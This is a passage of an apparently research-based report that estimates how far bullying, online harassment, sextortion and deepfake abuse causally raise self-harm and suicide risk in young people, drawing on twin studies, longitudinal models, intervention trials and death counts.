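*The persistent and pervasive impact of being bullied in childhood and adolescence* (Arseneault, 2017) reviewed three other studies that compared identical twins and examined mental health more broadly. In one, from Virginia, bullied twins were three times as likely as their co-twins to report suicidal ideation in young adulthood. In another, the bullied twin was more anxious for two years, but the difference was no longer significant after five years.

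Researchers have also used quasi-experimental methods that do not need twins, such as comparing periods when the same child was bullied more and less. A 2018 meta-analysis combined 16 quasi-experimental studies (101 estimates), including twin comparisons and propensity matching. Bullying raised symptoms such as anxiety and depression by 0.27 standard deviations (interval 0.05 to 0.49). The effect was 0.14 when different people reported the bullying and the symptoms. The long-term effect was 0.06, with an interval that included zero.

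By the usual conversion, 0.27 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.6, and 0.14 to about 1.3. The meta-analysis did not pool self-harm separately, but bullying probably causes self-harm largely by causing distress, so a corrected odds ratio for self-harm far above 1.6 would be surprising. The decline over time also suggests counting extra harm mostly in the months after the abuse, rather than assuming it continues for decades.

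### A link that disappeared within identical pairs

The association between bullying and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is an example of heavy confounding. Pol-Fuster, Fernández de la Cruz and colleagues (2024), in *Association between bullying victimization and obsessive-compulsive disorder*, studied 16,030 twins from the same Swedish programme. Each standard deviation increase in bullying at age 15 was associated with 1.32 times the odds of an OCD diagnosis (interval 1.21 to 1.44), but within identical pairs the odds ratio was 1.07 (0.74 to 1.56). The association with OCD symptoms at 18 also shrank, from 0.13 standard deviations in the whole sample to 0.11 within fraternal pairs and 0.03 within identical pairs, as one would expect if shared genes were responsible.

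Pol-Fuster and colleagues conclude that bullying is unlikely to have a strong causal effect on OCD, and that early signs of OCD may instead provoke bullying. Because the association between bullying and OCD disappeared in their twin comparison, it is more informative that the association between bullying and self-harm persisted in such a comparison.

The evidence that bullying does not cause OCD is less firm than the evidence that it contributes to self-harm, though. The 1.07 depends on 34 identical pairs in which only one twin had a diagnosis, and its interval includes the original 1.32. For symptoms at 24, the association was only slightly smaller within identical pairs (0.08) than in the whole sample (0.11).

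### Why the corrected figure may be too low

Errors in measuring victimisation do more damage in a twin comparison than in an ordinary one. Twins' real experiences resemble each other, but the mistakes in their answers mostly do not. Subtracting one twin's score from the other's therefore cancels much of the real information and none of the error. If *r* is the reliability of the questionnaire (the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences) and *c* is the correlation between the twins' scores, then

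reliability of the difference = (*r* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

Pol-Fuster and colleagues report an internal consistency of 0.72 for the Swedish bullying questions, which can serve as a rough *r*. Suppose *c* is 0.4, an invented but plausible figure. The reliability of the difference is then 0.32 ÷ 0.6, or 0.53. Measurement error would shrink the association to 72% of its true size in the whole sample and to 53% within pairs, so the within-pair association would be about 26% smaller even without confounding. In O'Reilly and colleagues' data, comparing twins reduced the association with self-harm by 32%, so measurement error might account for most of that reduction.

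Internal consistency is an imperfect measure of reliability here, because pupils who are hit are not necessarily also excluded. But the British data also suggest substantial measurement error, since reports of victimisation from the young person, the co-twin and a parent correlated at only 0.34 to 0.38. Some of the disagreement is probably due to siblings and parents not knowing about all of the victimisation.

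Adjustment can also remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Two of the 11 factors in the British propensity score were victimisation and self-harm before age 12. If the same person abused a child from age 10 to 15, adjusting for the early years discounts some of the harm that abuse caused.

Harassing one twin may also harm the other. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that such carry-over would make the estimated harm too low, because the co-twin is no longer an unaffected comparison. Carry-over would be especially strong for a sexual deepfake of an identical twin, since the picture would look like both of them.

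A correction based on bullied twins may also be too large for some AI-enabled harassment. Bullies often choose vulnerable targets, but the boys in the Iowa case who made fake nudes of about 50 classmates can hardly have chosen only vulnerable ones. When perpetrators are less selective, there is less confounding to remove. This argument does not extend to image-based abuse in general, because victims in the Digital Life survey had experienced more hardship than other respondents.

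Finally, the corrected interval for suicide attempts includes 1, but the data fit an odds ratio of about 1.6 as well as they fit no effect. Only 79 people in the study had attempted suicide. If the true odds ratio were 1.50, the same as for self-harm, a study this precise would have found a statistically significant result only about 45% of the time. Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge that low statistical power might explain the nonsignificant result. However, the interval excludes the uncorrected estimate of 3.14, so the data are much stronger evidence against a large effect than against any effect at all.

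### Why it may still be too high

A twin comparison cannot control for factors that differ between the twins. O'Reilly and colleagues give school performance and problem-solving skills as examples. One twin may also fall in with a different group of friends, start using drugs or become ill, and any of these could lead to both victimisation and self-harm. The British propensity score accounts for such differences only if they had appeared by age 12, but the victimisation and self-harm could have happened at any time up to 18.

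The same young people usually reported both the victimisation and the self-harm. When Baldwin and colleagues used a co-twin's or parent's report of victimisation instead, the uncorrected odds ratio for self-harm fell from 2.38 to about 2.0. If the corrected odds ratio of 1.50 shrank in proportion, it would be about 1.4. Part of that fall may reflect abuse that relatives did not know about.

Vrijen and colleagues found that pupils who said they were bullied had more emotional problems later, but pupils whom classmates named as victims did not. Some of the reported bullying may therefore be a matter of perception. But classmates miss a great deal, especially online, so pupils they don't name may still have been bullied. Differences in perception should matter less for sexual deepfakes, because a fake nude is less open to interpretation than a remark.

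### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

The E-value measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain an association entirely. It is the smallest risk ratio the confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome, after adjusting for the measured confounders.

The formula comes from a limit on the bias that a confounder can create. Suppose that a hidden factor is *a* times as common among the exposed as among the unexposed, and that it multiplies the risk of the outcome by *b*. It can inflate a risk ratio by at most

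*a* × *b* ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

Setting *a* and *b* equal, and requiring the result to match the whole observed risk ratio (RR), gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For self-harm in the British study, the corrected odds ratio is 1.50. With the whole cohort's rate of 13.4% as the baseline, this converts to a risk ratio of 1.41. The E-value is then 1.41 + √(1.41 × 0.41), or about 2.2. The same calculation for the lower end of the confidence interval shows how strong any remaining confounding would have to be to make the result statistically compatible with no effect.

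| Association | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | E-value | E-value for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, British twins, uncorrected | 2.38 | 2.01 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Self-harm, British twins, corrected | 1.50 | 1.41 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Suicide attempt, British twins, corrected | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Suicide attempt after online bullying, Swedish twins, corrected | 1.73 | 1.69 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

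To explain the corrected self-harm result, a hidden factor would have to be 2.2 times as common in the more victimised twin and also multiply the risk of self-harm by 2.2. If it were only 1.5 times as common, it would have to multiply the risk by about 7.5.

Correcting for genes, upbringing and the 11 early factors divided the risk ratio by 1.43, from 2.01 to 1.41. Reducing it to 1 would mean dividing it by almost as much again, using only causes that differ between identical twins and had not shown up by the age of 12. That seems unlikely for any one ordinary cause, but a depressive episode that began at 13 might be strong enough. If such episodes were twice as common in the more victimised twins and quadrupled the risk of self-harm, they could inflate the risk ratio by a factor of up to 1.6. Several weaker causes could together have the same effect.

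The lower limit for suicide attempts in the British study has an E-value of 1, which means that chance could explain the result without any hidden confounder. The Swedish result for online bullying is only slightly stronger, since a confounder with risk ratios of 1.3 would be enough to make it statistically insignificant.

### Corrected figures to use

We can correct the pooled cyberbullying figures by raising each one to the power of the share of the association left after correction. For self-harm, the British share of 47% reduces the pooled figure from 2.35 to 1.5, and the Swedish share gives almost the same result. For suicide attempts, the British share reduces the pooled figure from 2.57 to 1.2, and the Swedish share reduces it to 1.5.

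| Outcome | Pooled odds ratio, uncorrected | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal ideation | 2.15 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Self-harm | 2.35 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Suicide attempt | 2.57 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The low and high figures come from the British confidence intervals. They are a rough guide, because those intervals are for each additional type of severe victimisation, not for cyberbullying. The low figure for attempts is 1.0 instead of 0.83 because there is no good reason to think harassment protects people from suicide attempts.

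A central figure above 1 for attempts reflects a judgement that bullying probably contributes to them. It would be odd for harassment to cause self-harm and suicidal thoughts but have no effect on attempts, and the Swedish data show an association after correction. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm*, a 2026 review, similarly describes bullying as a risk marker and a potentially modifiable contributor, not the single explanation for any individual's suicidal outcome.

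For image-based abuse, the correction should start from the Digital Life survey's raw odds ratio of 2.3 for suicide attempts, which gives a corrected ratio between 1.2 and 1.4. The survey's adjusted ratio of 1.8 already accounts for financial hardship and some other shared causes, so applying the Swedish share to it would give 1.3 but correct for financial hardship twice.

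## Testing whether distress comes before the harassment

Distress and harassment each seem to raise the risk of the other. Pooled longitudinal studies find links of almost equal size in both directions. Studies that track changes within the same person find that distress leads to harassment at least as often as they find the reverse. This is a reason to lower the corrected odds ratios, but only a little, because the twin studies behind them already allowed for some earlier distress.

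### How distress can raise exposure

Psychologists use the term "stress generation" for the idea that depressed people's behaviour affects how others treat them. Classmates may find an adolescent who seems lonely and sad less attractive company and reject them. Isolated pupils have fewer friends to defend them. According to *Introduction to the special section on predictors and outcomes of peer victimization* (Garandeau, Malamut and Laninga-Wijnen, 2025), Finnish adolescents with more anxiety and low mood reported more victimisation later in the school year, as did those whom classmates rejected. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm* cites a meta-analysis in which young people with psychiatric or neurodevelopmental conditions had 2.85 times the odds of being victims of traditional bullying.

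Vulnerability does not make harassment inevitable, though. Garandeau and colleagues also describe a study of more than 58,000 Finnish pupils, some of whom had recently changed schools. Newcomers who had often been bullied at their old school reported less bullying than established pupils with similar histories. Whether vulnerable people are harassed therefore depends a lot on those around them.

Distressed teenagers may also spend more time online, where more people can reach them, but the evidence that this leads to more harassment is weaker than it looks. *Longitudinal Relations Between Social Media Use and Cyberbullying Victimization Across Adolescence* (Nobakht, Wichstrøm and Steinsbekk, 2025) followed 781 young Norwegians to the age of 18. Those who posted more on average also suffered more cyberbullying on average (a correlation of 0.64). But when a teenager posted, liked or commented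 more than usual, cyberbullying did not rise two years later. The study did not measure private conversations with strangers, which are probably the more important risk for sextortion.

Some offenders look for vulnerable targets. Even a blackmailer who messages hundreds of teenagers at random will get furthest with those lonely enough to keep talking.

Finally, distressed people may remember more abuse or interpret more remarks as abuse. This bias appears modest, because most of the association in the British twin study remained when Baldwin and colleagues used a co-twin's or parent's report of the victimisation instead.

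### What repeated measurements can separate

Researchers who measure both harassment and distress at least twice can estimate the two directions together. The usual method, the cross-lagged panel model, fits two equations:

later distress = *a* × earlier distress + *b* × earlier harassment

later harassment = *c* × earlier harassment + *d* × earlier distress

The coefficient *b* shows whether harassed pupils become more distressed than their earlier distress would predict. The coefficient *d* shows whether distressed pupils suffer more harassment than their earlier harassment would predict, which would be reverse causation.

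*The bidirectional relationships between cyberbullying and depression* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 longitudinal studies of children, adolescents and adults. Cyberbullying victimisation correlated with later depression at 0.246, and depression correlated with later victimisation at 0.229. The usual conversion gives odds ratios of about 2.5 and 2.3. The strength of both links varied with age but not with sex or the time between surveys.

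The near-equality may arise because some people have persistently high levels of both harassment and distress due to other factors, so it does not establish that about half of the association is reverse causation. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm* makes this point about cross-lagged studies in general, which show that pupils who are more victimised than their peers later have more symptoms, but not that a pupil's symptoms increase after that pupil is victimised more.

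A calculation shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose that half of the variation in each measure reflects stable differences between pupils, and that these stable levels correlate at 0.54, the figure in *Developmental Relations Between Peer Victimization, Emotional Symptoms, and Disability/Chronic Condition in Adolescence*. Suppose also that harassment and distress have no effect on each other. Each measure will then correlate at 0.5 with itself over time, and the two measures will correlate at 0.27. The cross-lagged model would give

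*b* = *d* = (0.27 − 0.27 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.27²) ≈ 0.15

So the model would estimate a moderate effect in both directions when neither effect existed. Adjusting for one earlier measurement of distress does not solve the problem, because a single survey measures a person's usual level of distress imperfectly.

### Change within the same person

The random-intercept cross-lagged model addresses this by estimating each person's usual levels of harassment and distress. It then tests whether more harassment than usual predicts more distress than usual later, and vice versa. This removes the influence of genes, family background and anything else that has a constant effect on a person.

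Four studies used this method on similar questions. *Bidirectional Associations Between Cyberbullying Victimization, Non-Suicidal Self-Injury, and Depressive Symptoms in Adolescents* (Calvete, Ayala and colleagues) surveyed Spanish pupils every three months. *Longitudinal relations among family dysfunction, depressive symptoms, and cyberbullying involvement* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) followed Chinese children who were about 10 at the start. *Reciprocal associations between peer problems and non-suicidal self-injury throughout adolescence* (De Luca, Giletta and colleagues, 2022) asked American pupils to name classmates whom others threatened, hurt, excluded or gossiped about. *Developmental Relations Between Bullying Victimization and Suicidal Ideation* (Zhu, Griffiths and colleagues, 2022) used a Zurich cohort and counted both online and offline bullying.

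| Study | Sample | Time between surveys | Harassment predicts later distress | Distress predicts later harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvete and colleagues | 909 | 3 months | Yes, depressive symptoms | Yes for depressive symptoms, no for self-injury |
| Zhou and colleagues | 3,743 | 6 months | No | Yes, depressive symptoms |
| De Luca and colleagues | 866 | 1 year | No, for self-injury | Yes for self-injury, but less consistently after allowing for depression |
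| Zhu and colleagues | 1,465 | 2 to 3 years | Yes, suicidal ideation and depressive symptoms, from 15 to 17 | Yes for depressive symptoms from 15 to 17, in some models |

All four found some path from distress to harassment, but only two found a path from harassment to distress, which an estimate of harm depends on. *Developmental Relations Between Peer Victimization, Emotional Symptoms, and Disability/Chronic Condition in Adolescence* found no significant path in either direction. The result from De Luca and colleagues is useful because classmates reported the victimisation, so a self-injuring pupil's gloomier view of events cannot explain it. Stigma might explain it, if classmates treat pupils who self-injure as strange.

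The results from the Zurich data also depend heavily on the choice of model. The ordinary cross-lagged model suggested that bullying at 15 led to suicidal ideation at 20 through depression at 17, and that suicidal ideation at 15 led to bullying at 20, also through depression at 17. Neither path appeared in the within-person model, but a direct link from bullying at 15 to suicidal ideation at 17 remained, with a standardised coefficient of 0.09 to 0.10. The coefficients from depression to later bullying were about the same size.

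These studies probably understate the harm of harassment, for two reasons. First, long gaps between surveys can hide a short crisis. De Luca and colleagues suggest this as a reason for their null result, and the study with the shortest interval did find an effect on depressive symptoms. Second, the method leaves out the effects of constant abuse. If someone harasses a pupil steadily from 13 to 17, the resulting distress becomes part of that pupil's "usual level", and the model doesn't count it as an effect of the harassment.

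The method also does not control for causes that change over time. For example, a family breakdown at 15 could make a pupil both more depressed and an easier target.

A rough calculation suggests that reverse causation could lower the corrected odds ratio for self-harm from 1.5 to about 1.35. If the effect of depression on later bullying is 0.10, and depression correlates at 0.3 with later self-harm (an invented but plausible value), the reverse path alone would create a correlation of 0.03 between bullying and self-harm, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.1. The calculation divides this out in full, as if the twin correction had removed none of it. The true reduction should be smaller, since the British analysis had already matched on emotional problems and self-harm before the age of 12.

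### What polygenic scores add

Polygenic scores help test the direction of causation because harassment cannot change the DNA a child inherited. If children with a higher inherited risk of depression are bullied more, the bullying cannot have caused that risk.

People with a greater inherited vulnerability to mental health problems are bullied slightly more. In a study by Schoeler and colleagues, summarised in a registered report by Baldwin and colleagues, genetic scores for depression, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and risk taking each predicted bullying victimisation, with standardised coefficients from 0.04 for risk taking to 0.07 for depression. The depression score therefore accounts for about half a percent of the variation in who is bullied. Inherited vulnerability must matter more than that, because the scores capture only a small part of it.

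A link between a child's genetic score for depression and bullying does not prove that distress itself attracts bullies. Parents pass on genes and also provide the home, so a high score may partly indicate a depressed parent. Children prone to depression may also report more bullying than others observe. *A multi-informant and multi-polygenic approach to understanding predictors of peer victimisation* compared reports from 536 Canadian twins, their classmates and their teachers. Scores related to mental health predicted the twins' own reports. Broadly the same scores predicted victimisation in all three groups' reports, but the strength of the links varied, so perception may explain part of the association.

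Harassment can still cause distress even if genes help to explain who is harassed. *Polygenic Scores and Networks of Psychopathology Symptoms* reports that polygenic scores for depression and body mass index were associated with being bullied, which was in turn associated with loneliness and unhappiness. Some of the inherited risk of depression may therefore act through bullying, in which case preventing the bullying would prevent some of the depression.

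### Whether deepfake abuse is different

Reverse causation seems less likely for sexual deepfakes than for most online abuse, because someone can make a deepfake without the victim doing anything. Sextortion, by contrast, usually requires the target to answer messages, and often to send a picture, and a lonely or depressed teenager may be more likely to do both.

The argument is strongest when perpetrators target people almost indiscriminately, as in the Iowa case. It is weaker when someone makes a single image to humiliate a particular person, because the perpetrator may choose a pupil who already has few friends. Distress could also affect who finds out about an image. An anxious person may search for their own name more often, while friends may hide an image from someone they think couldn't cope.

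The simplest test is to measure pupils' mental health, then ask a year later who has become the target of a deepfake. If perpetrators choose at random, future victims should be no more depressed at the start than other pupils. If 3% of pupils become victims in a year, a study of about 5,000 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between depression rates of 30% among future victims and 20% among the rest.

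Researchers could also compare victims' self-harm in the months before and after they discovered the image, since many learn of it well after it was made. A jump after discovery would be strong evidence of harm, whereas a rise that began earlier would suggest that victims were already distressed, or that classmates had seen the image and begun treating them differently. A third design would take cases in which one perpetrator made images of many pupils and compare those pupils with others in the same year group. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm* calls for natural experiments of this general kind, and for studies that record whether abuse involved generated or manipulated media.

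### Programmes that reduce bullying

Researchers cannot ethically assign people to be harassed, but they can assign schools to programmes that reduce harassment. If self-harm then falls in those schools, prior distress is an unlikely explanation, because pupils' distress did not determine which schools got the programme.

*What Works for Whom in School-Based Anti-bullying Interventions* (Hensums, de Mooij and colleagues, 2022) pooled the individual answers of 39,793 young people from 10 studies of nine programmes. Victimisation fell by 0.14 standard deviations, equivalent to an odds ratio of 0.77 (interval 0.71 to 0.83). Programmes worked better for pupils who were victimised more at the start, although that finding depended on which studies the researchers included. Some of the studies had a control group but no random assignment, and only 13 of the 36 eligible research teams shared their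 data.

This shows that programmes can reduce harassment, but Hensums and colleagues did not analyse mental health. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm* cites two other meta-analyses that did. In one, which covered 69 randomised trials, mental health problems improved by an average of 0.205 standard deviations across 20 effect estimates (interval 0.133 to 0.277). In the other, which covered 22 controlled studies, internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and depression, improved by only 0.06 (0.028 to 0.101).

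The smaller figure is closer to what a causal effect of bullying would produce. If programmes helped only by reducing victimisation, and each standard deviation of victimisation added 0.25 standard deviations of distress, then a 0.14 reduction in victimisation would reduce distress by about 0.035 (0.14 × 0.25). The improvement of 0.205 is about six times as large, so it must come mostly from other features of the programmes, such as lessons on managing emotions, or from biased studies. Even a well-run trial therefore cannot separate the effect of harassment from the effects of whatever else the school changed.

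Evidence on self-harm is much scarcer. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm* gives pooled trial results for internalising symptoms, anxiety and depression but none for self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and lists both as outcomes for future trials to measure. *Development and evaluation of a school-based bullying prevention program (Bullying&You)* is a protocol, without results, for a trial that will randomise groups of pupils and measure self-harm as a secondary outcome in secondary schools at two annual follow-ups.

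That trial is unlikely to settle the matter whatever it finds. In the data that Hensums and colleagues pooled, 16.1% of pupils reported regular victimisation. An odds ratio of 0.77 would lower this by 3.2 points, to about 12.9%. If 13% of other pupils self-harm and the true odds ratio for victims is 1.5, each victim has an extra risk of about 5.3 points. The programme would therefore reduce self-harm across the school by about 0.17 of a percentage point. Detecting a change that small would take more than 600,000 pupils in each arm, so a trial that finds no effect on self-harm should not count as evidence that harassment is harmless.

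Some victims can also do worse than an average suggests. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm* describes a "healthy context paradox", in which pupils who remain victims in schools with little bullying are worse off than victims elsewhere, perhaps because they feel singled out. A successful anti-bullying programme could then reduce the number of victims while raising the average harm to those who remain.

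### Using parents' reports as an instrument

An instrumental variable is something that is related to the exposure but to the outcome only through the exposure. *The Causal Effects of Adolescent School Bullying Victimisation on Later Life Outcomes* (2019) applied the idea to a cohort of English adolescents who reported five types of bullying in three surveys between the ages of 13 and 16. The researchers used parents' reports of the bullying as an instrument for the children's own. In its simplest form, the calculation is

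effect = covariance of parent's report and outcome ÷ covariance of parent's report and child's report

It is meant to correct for measurement error, which weakens associations here as it does in twin comparisons. The parent and child make different mistakes, so what they agree on is a better guide to what happened. The results pointed to important effects on education, earnings and mental ill-health at 25, stronger than simple correlations suggested.

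The method makes the strong assumption that a parent's report is linked to the child's later health only through the actual bullying. An anxious parent may report more bullying and also pass on a tendency to anxiety. Parents also learn about bullying mainly from their children, so a child who mistakes a harmless remark for hostility may lead the parent to report bullying that did not happen. Either problem would make the estimate too high.

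The instrument also does little to address reverse causation. If a depressed child attracts bullies, the parent and child will both report real bullying, and the estimated effect of bullying will include distress that came before it. The researchers controlled for many background characteristics and tested how sensitive their results were to unobserved ones, but those checks are separate from the instrument. The study is therefore better evidence that measurement error hides some of the harm than that harassment causes all of it. The researchers also measured general mental ill-health, so the study gives no odds ratio for self-harm.

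### The average victim and the vulnerable victim

Prior vulnerability lowers the share of victims' distress that harassment explains, but harassment may still harm vulnerable people as much as others, or more. Earlier distress raises a person's baseline risk, so the same odds ratio produces a larger absolute increase in risk.

In the invented survey near the start, 35% of pupils with earlier depression self-harmed without any harassment, compared with 10% of the others. If harassment multiplies the odds by 1.5 in both groups, the rates become 44.7% and 14.3%. The extra risk is 9.7 percentage points for a pupil who was already depressed and 4.3 for one who was not. The table applies these figures to two kinds of perpetrator.

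| | Perpetrators choose at random | Perpetrators choose vulnerable pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Victims already depressed | 20% | 60% |
| Victims who would have self-harmed anyway | 15% | 25% |
| Victims who self-harm after harassment | 20.4% | 32.5% |
| Gap between victims and other pupils (15%) | 5.4 points | 17.5 points |
| Part of the gap that harassment causes | 5.4 points (all of it) | 7.5 points (43%) |

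When perpetrators choose vulnerable pupils, harassment explains only 43% of the gap but causes about 40% more self-harm per victim. An analyst who looked only at the 43% might wrongly conclude that the harm was smaller.

It is uncertain whether the odds ratio is the same for both groups. In *Investigating the relationship between bullying involvement and self-harmful thoughts and behaviour*, Moore, Sayal and colleagues (2022) reviewed 57 studies of who is most affected and why. They concluded that depression plays a key role in linking victimisation to self-harm, and that girls involved in bullying may be at greater risk of suicide. But nearly all the studies were cross-sectional, and researchers had rarely repeated one another's designs. If harassment instead adds the same number of percentage points to everyone's risk, as in the original invented survey, it increases self-harm no more in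 vulnerable victims than in others.

The baseline rate in an estimate should describe the people perpetrators target. The general rate for teenagers is reasonable for deepfakes of a whole school class. A higher baseline is more realistic for sextortion or a sustained campaign against one isolated pupil, but it should be combined with an odds ratio corrected for earlier distress, because an uncorrected ratio would count the victims' prior vulnerability twice.

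## From survey answers to suicide deaths

For every 100,000 young people who suffer online harassment in a given year, a reasonable central estimate is roughly one to four additional deaths by suicide, depending mainly on the country's suicide rate. The evidence is also compatible with no additional deaths. The estimate combines survey results on suicide attempts with national death rates, and official records of deaths that followed harassment provide a rough check. (In the UK, anyone who needs support can call Samaritans on 116 123. In the United States, people can call or text 988.)

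### Why cohorts contain almost no deaths

Suicide is rare enough that a study of a few thousand young people will usually record none. Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *Online harms?*, identified 595 suicides among people aged 10 to 19 in the UK from 2014 to 2016, a rate of 2.7 per 100,000 a year. At that rate, we would expect about 0.4 deaths among the 2,232 British twins between the ages of 12 and 18, so we can't infer anything about harassment's effect on suicide from the absence of deaths in that cohort.

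Measuring the effect directly would take a very large study. If one young person in ten is a victim and harassment multiplies the risk of suicide by 1.5, researchers would need about 530 suicides to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is nearly three years of suicides among people aged 10 to 19 in the UK, and researchers would have had to ask all 7 million people in that age group about bullying beforehand.

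Larger surveys of suicidal thoughts would not fill the gap, because the young people who die differ from those who report such thoughts. *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (Ananthasubramaniam, Thulin et al., 2025) cites figures showing that 20.4% of young Americans seriously considered suicide in a year and 9.4% attempted it. Among Americans aged 10 to 24, about 0.01% die by suicide each year. Males account for most of the deaths, partly because their attempts are much more often fatal.

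### From attempts to deaths

The first way to estimate deaths is to multiply the number of extra attempts by the share of attempts that are fatal. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues cite 41 first attempts for each death among young people, and 16 for each death among males. If males account for four in five of the deaths, there must be about 140 first attempts for each death among females. The same number of extra attempts would then lead to nearly nine times as many deaths among boys as among girls.

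These ratios give very high results when applied to survey data. If 3% of teenagers attempt suicide in a year, the corrected odds ratio of 1.4 would raise this to about 4.15% among victims, or 1,150 additional attempts per 100,000 victims.

| Attempts per death | Where the ratio comes from | Additional deaths per 100,000 victims |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | First attempts by young males | 72 |
| 41 | First attempts by all young people | 28 |
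| 273 | The assumed 3% attempt rate, divided by the US suicide rate at ages 10 to 24 | 4.2 |

The first two results are implausible. The suicide rate among all Americans aged 10 to 24 was 11.0 per 100,000 in 2021, so 28 additional deaths would mean that harassment multiplies the risk of death by about 3.5 while multiplying the risk of an attempt by only 1.4.

The survey figure of 9.4% implies that about 850 young people attempt suicide for each one who dies, far above the ratio of 41 to 1. The surveys and the ratio probably count different attempts. Teenagers who answer yes in a survey may be describing attempts that no doctor knew about, whereas the ratio probably covers mainly attempts that came to medical attention.

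An analyst should therefore calculate the ratio from the same kind of attempts as the odds ratio. The attempt rate then cancels out:

additional deaths = attempt rate × (risk ratio − 1) × (suicide rate ÷ attempt rate) = suicide rate × (risk ratio − 1)

The estimate now depends on the risk ratio and on the population's suicide rate, which varies a great deal. The table uses the central and high odds ratios for attempts, 1.4 and 2.0, which convert to risk ratios of 1.38 and 1.94. The low estimate is zero in every row.

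| Population | Suicides per 100,000 a year | Additional deaths per 100,000 victims, central | Additional deaths per 100,000 victims, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, ages 9–17, year to March 2020 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| UK, ages 10–19, 2014–16 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| England and Wales, ages 10–24, 2020 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| United States, ages 10–24, 2021 | 11.0 | 4.2 | 10.4 |

The first row comes from *Suicide in Children and Young People* (Sleap, Williams and colleagues, 2021), a report from England's National Child Mortality Database. Of the 108 children who died by suicide in the year it covers, 84 were aged 15 to 17 and 24 were 14 or younger. The older group had about seven times as many deaths per year of age, so an estimate that applies one rate to all victims aged 9 to 17 will be too high for 12-year-olds and too low for 17-year-olds. The rate was also higher for boys (2.2 per 100,000)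 than for girls (1.5).

This method assumes that suicide attempts caused by harassment are as likely to be fatal as other attempts. No study cited here tested that assumption. The method also uses the average suicide rate as the baseline, which is too low when perpetrators target vulnerable people.

### Counting deaths after sextortion

The second way to estimate deaths is to count those in which investigators recorded harassment. The most prominent counts concern financial sextortion, in which blackmailers demand money. From October 2021 to March 2023, the FBI and the investigative arm of the US Department of Homeland Security received over 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors, involving at least 12,600 victims and at least 14 suicides, according to NPR Illinois' *FBI warns about growing threat of sextortion* (2024). By early 2024, the FBI knew of more than 20 deaths in all.

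The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, has a higher count of at least 36 teenagers since 2021, cited by FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. Coffren (2025), in *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that NCMEC knew of more than three dozen teenage boys who had died, and that there were probably others whose deaths nobody had connected to sextortion.

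Press accounts of these counts contradict one another:

- Fox 5 NY's *Sextortion cases led to alarming number of suicides, FBI says* gives 20 deaths for the 18 months in which NPR Illinois gives 14, perhaps because it applied the overall total to the shorter period.
- Euro Weekly News' *FBI and UK alarmed by shocking rise of children sextortion* (2025) describes the three dozen deaths as worldwide, while ABC15, an American television station, describes them as nationwide.
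- The Guardian Nigeria's *22 Nigerians arrested for sextortion in FBI-led operations* reports that about half of the 22 suspects were directly linked to victims who had died. The Eagle Online, another Nigerian outlet, reports that at least one arrest was linked to an American victim's death.

The last two accounts could both be true. Several suspects may be linked to the same death, so "half of 22" does not necessarily mean 11 deaths.

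The estimated risk of suicide per victim varies about a hundredfold depending on which count of victims is used. Fourteen deaths among 12,600 known victims is about 110 per 100,000. But known victims are those the authorities learned about, and the authorities are much more likely to learn about a death than about a threat that a teenager ignored. In the Cyberbullying Research Center's survey, 15.4% of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 had experienced sextortion, which is roughly 3.2 million people. Thirty-six deaths among 3.2 million victims is about 1 per 100,000.

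Both rates are rough, but the lower one is closer to the truth for victims in general. The 3.2 million includes threats from former partners and demands for more images as well as for money. The 36 excludes deaths that nobody linked to sextortion and all deaths of adults, although FinCEN notes that many victims are over 18. Even so, the count is far below the hundreds of deaths a year that would be likely if the 19-fold association with suicide attempts in the Center's survey were causal.

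Hotline reports are a poor guide to the trend in deaths, as they are to the number of victims. NCMEC received 10,731 reports of financial sextortion in 2022 and, according to NCMEC (2026), more than 50,000 in 2025. Coffren attributes much of the recent growth in reports of online enticement, the wider category that includes sextortion, to a 2024 US law that required platforms to report it.

Court cases provide good evidence of what perpetrators did, but not of rates. FinCEN describes two men who extorted more than 100 people, one of whom, a 17-year-old, died. This case can't be used to estimate the share of sextortion victims who die, because the death is probably why investigators pursued it so far. The men admitted to conspiracy to sexually exploit minors, so the court could convict them without determining everything that contributed to the death.

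### How many deaths involve AI

Very few deaths have a documented link to AI-made images. CBS News' *A teen died after being blackmailed with A.I.-generated nudes* reports one, and Coffren's testimony refers to that report. The FBI and NCMEC totals do not separate deaths involving fabricated images from those involving real ones, so they cannot be used to count deaths after AI-enabled harassment.

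Investigators would need the image or the perpetrator's files, as well as the messages, to establish beyond doubt that AI was involved. A frightened teenager may not be able to tell whether a picture was made with an image generator or ordinary editing software, or is a photograph of someone else, a trick that 23% of the sextortion victims in Thorn's survey reported. Families and reporters who see only the messages face the same difficulty.

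Two indirect calculations show how wide the uncertainty is. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 75 reports from members of the public in which a blackmailer had used generative AI for financial sextortion, out of 23,593 reports of financial sextortion from all sources. That is 0.3%, and 0.3% of 36 deaths is about 0.1. In Thorn's survey, however, 13% of sextortion victims said someone had made a deepfake nude of them to use as a threat, and 13% of 36 is about five.

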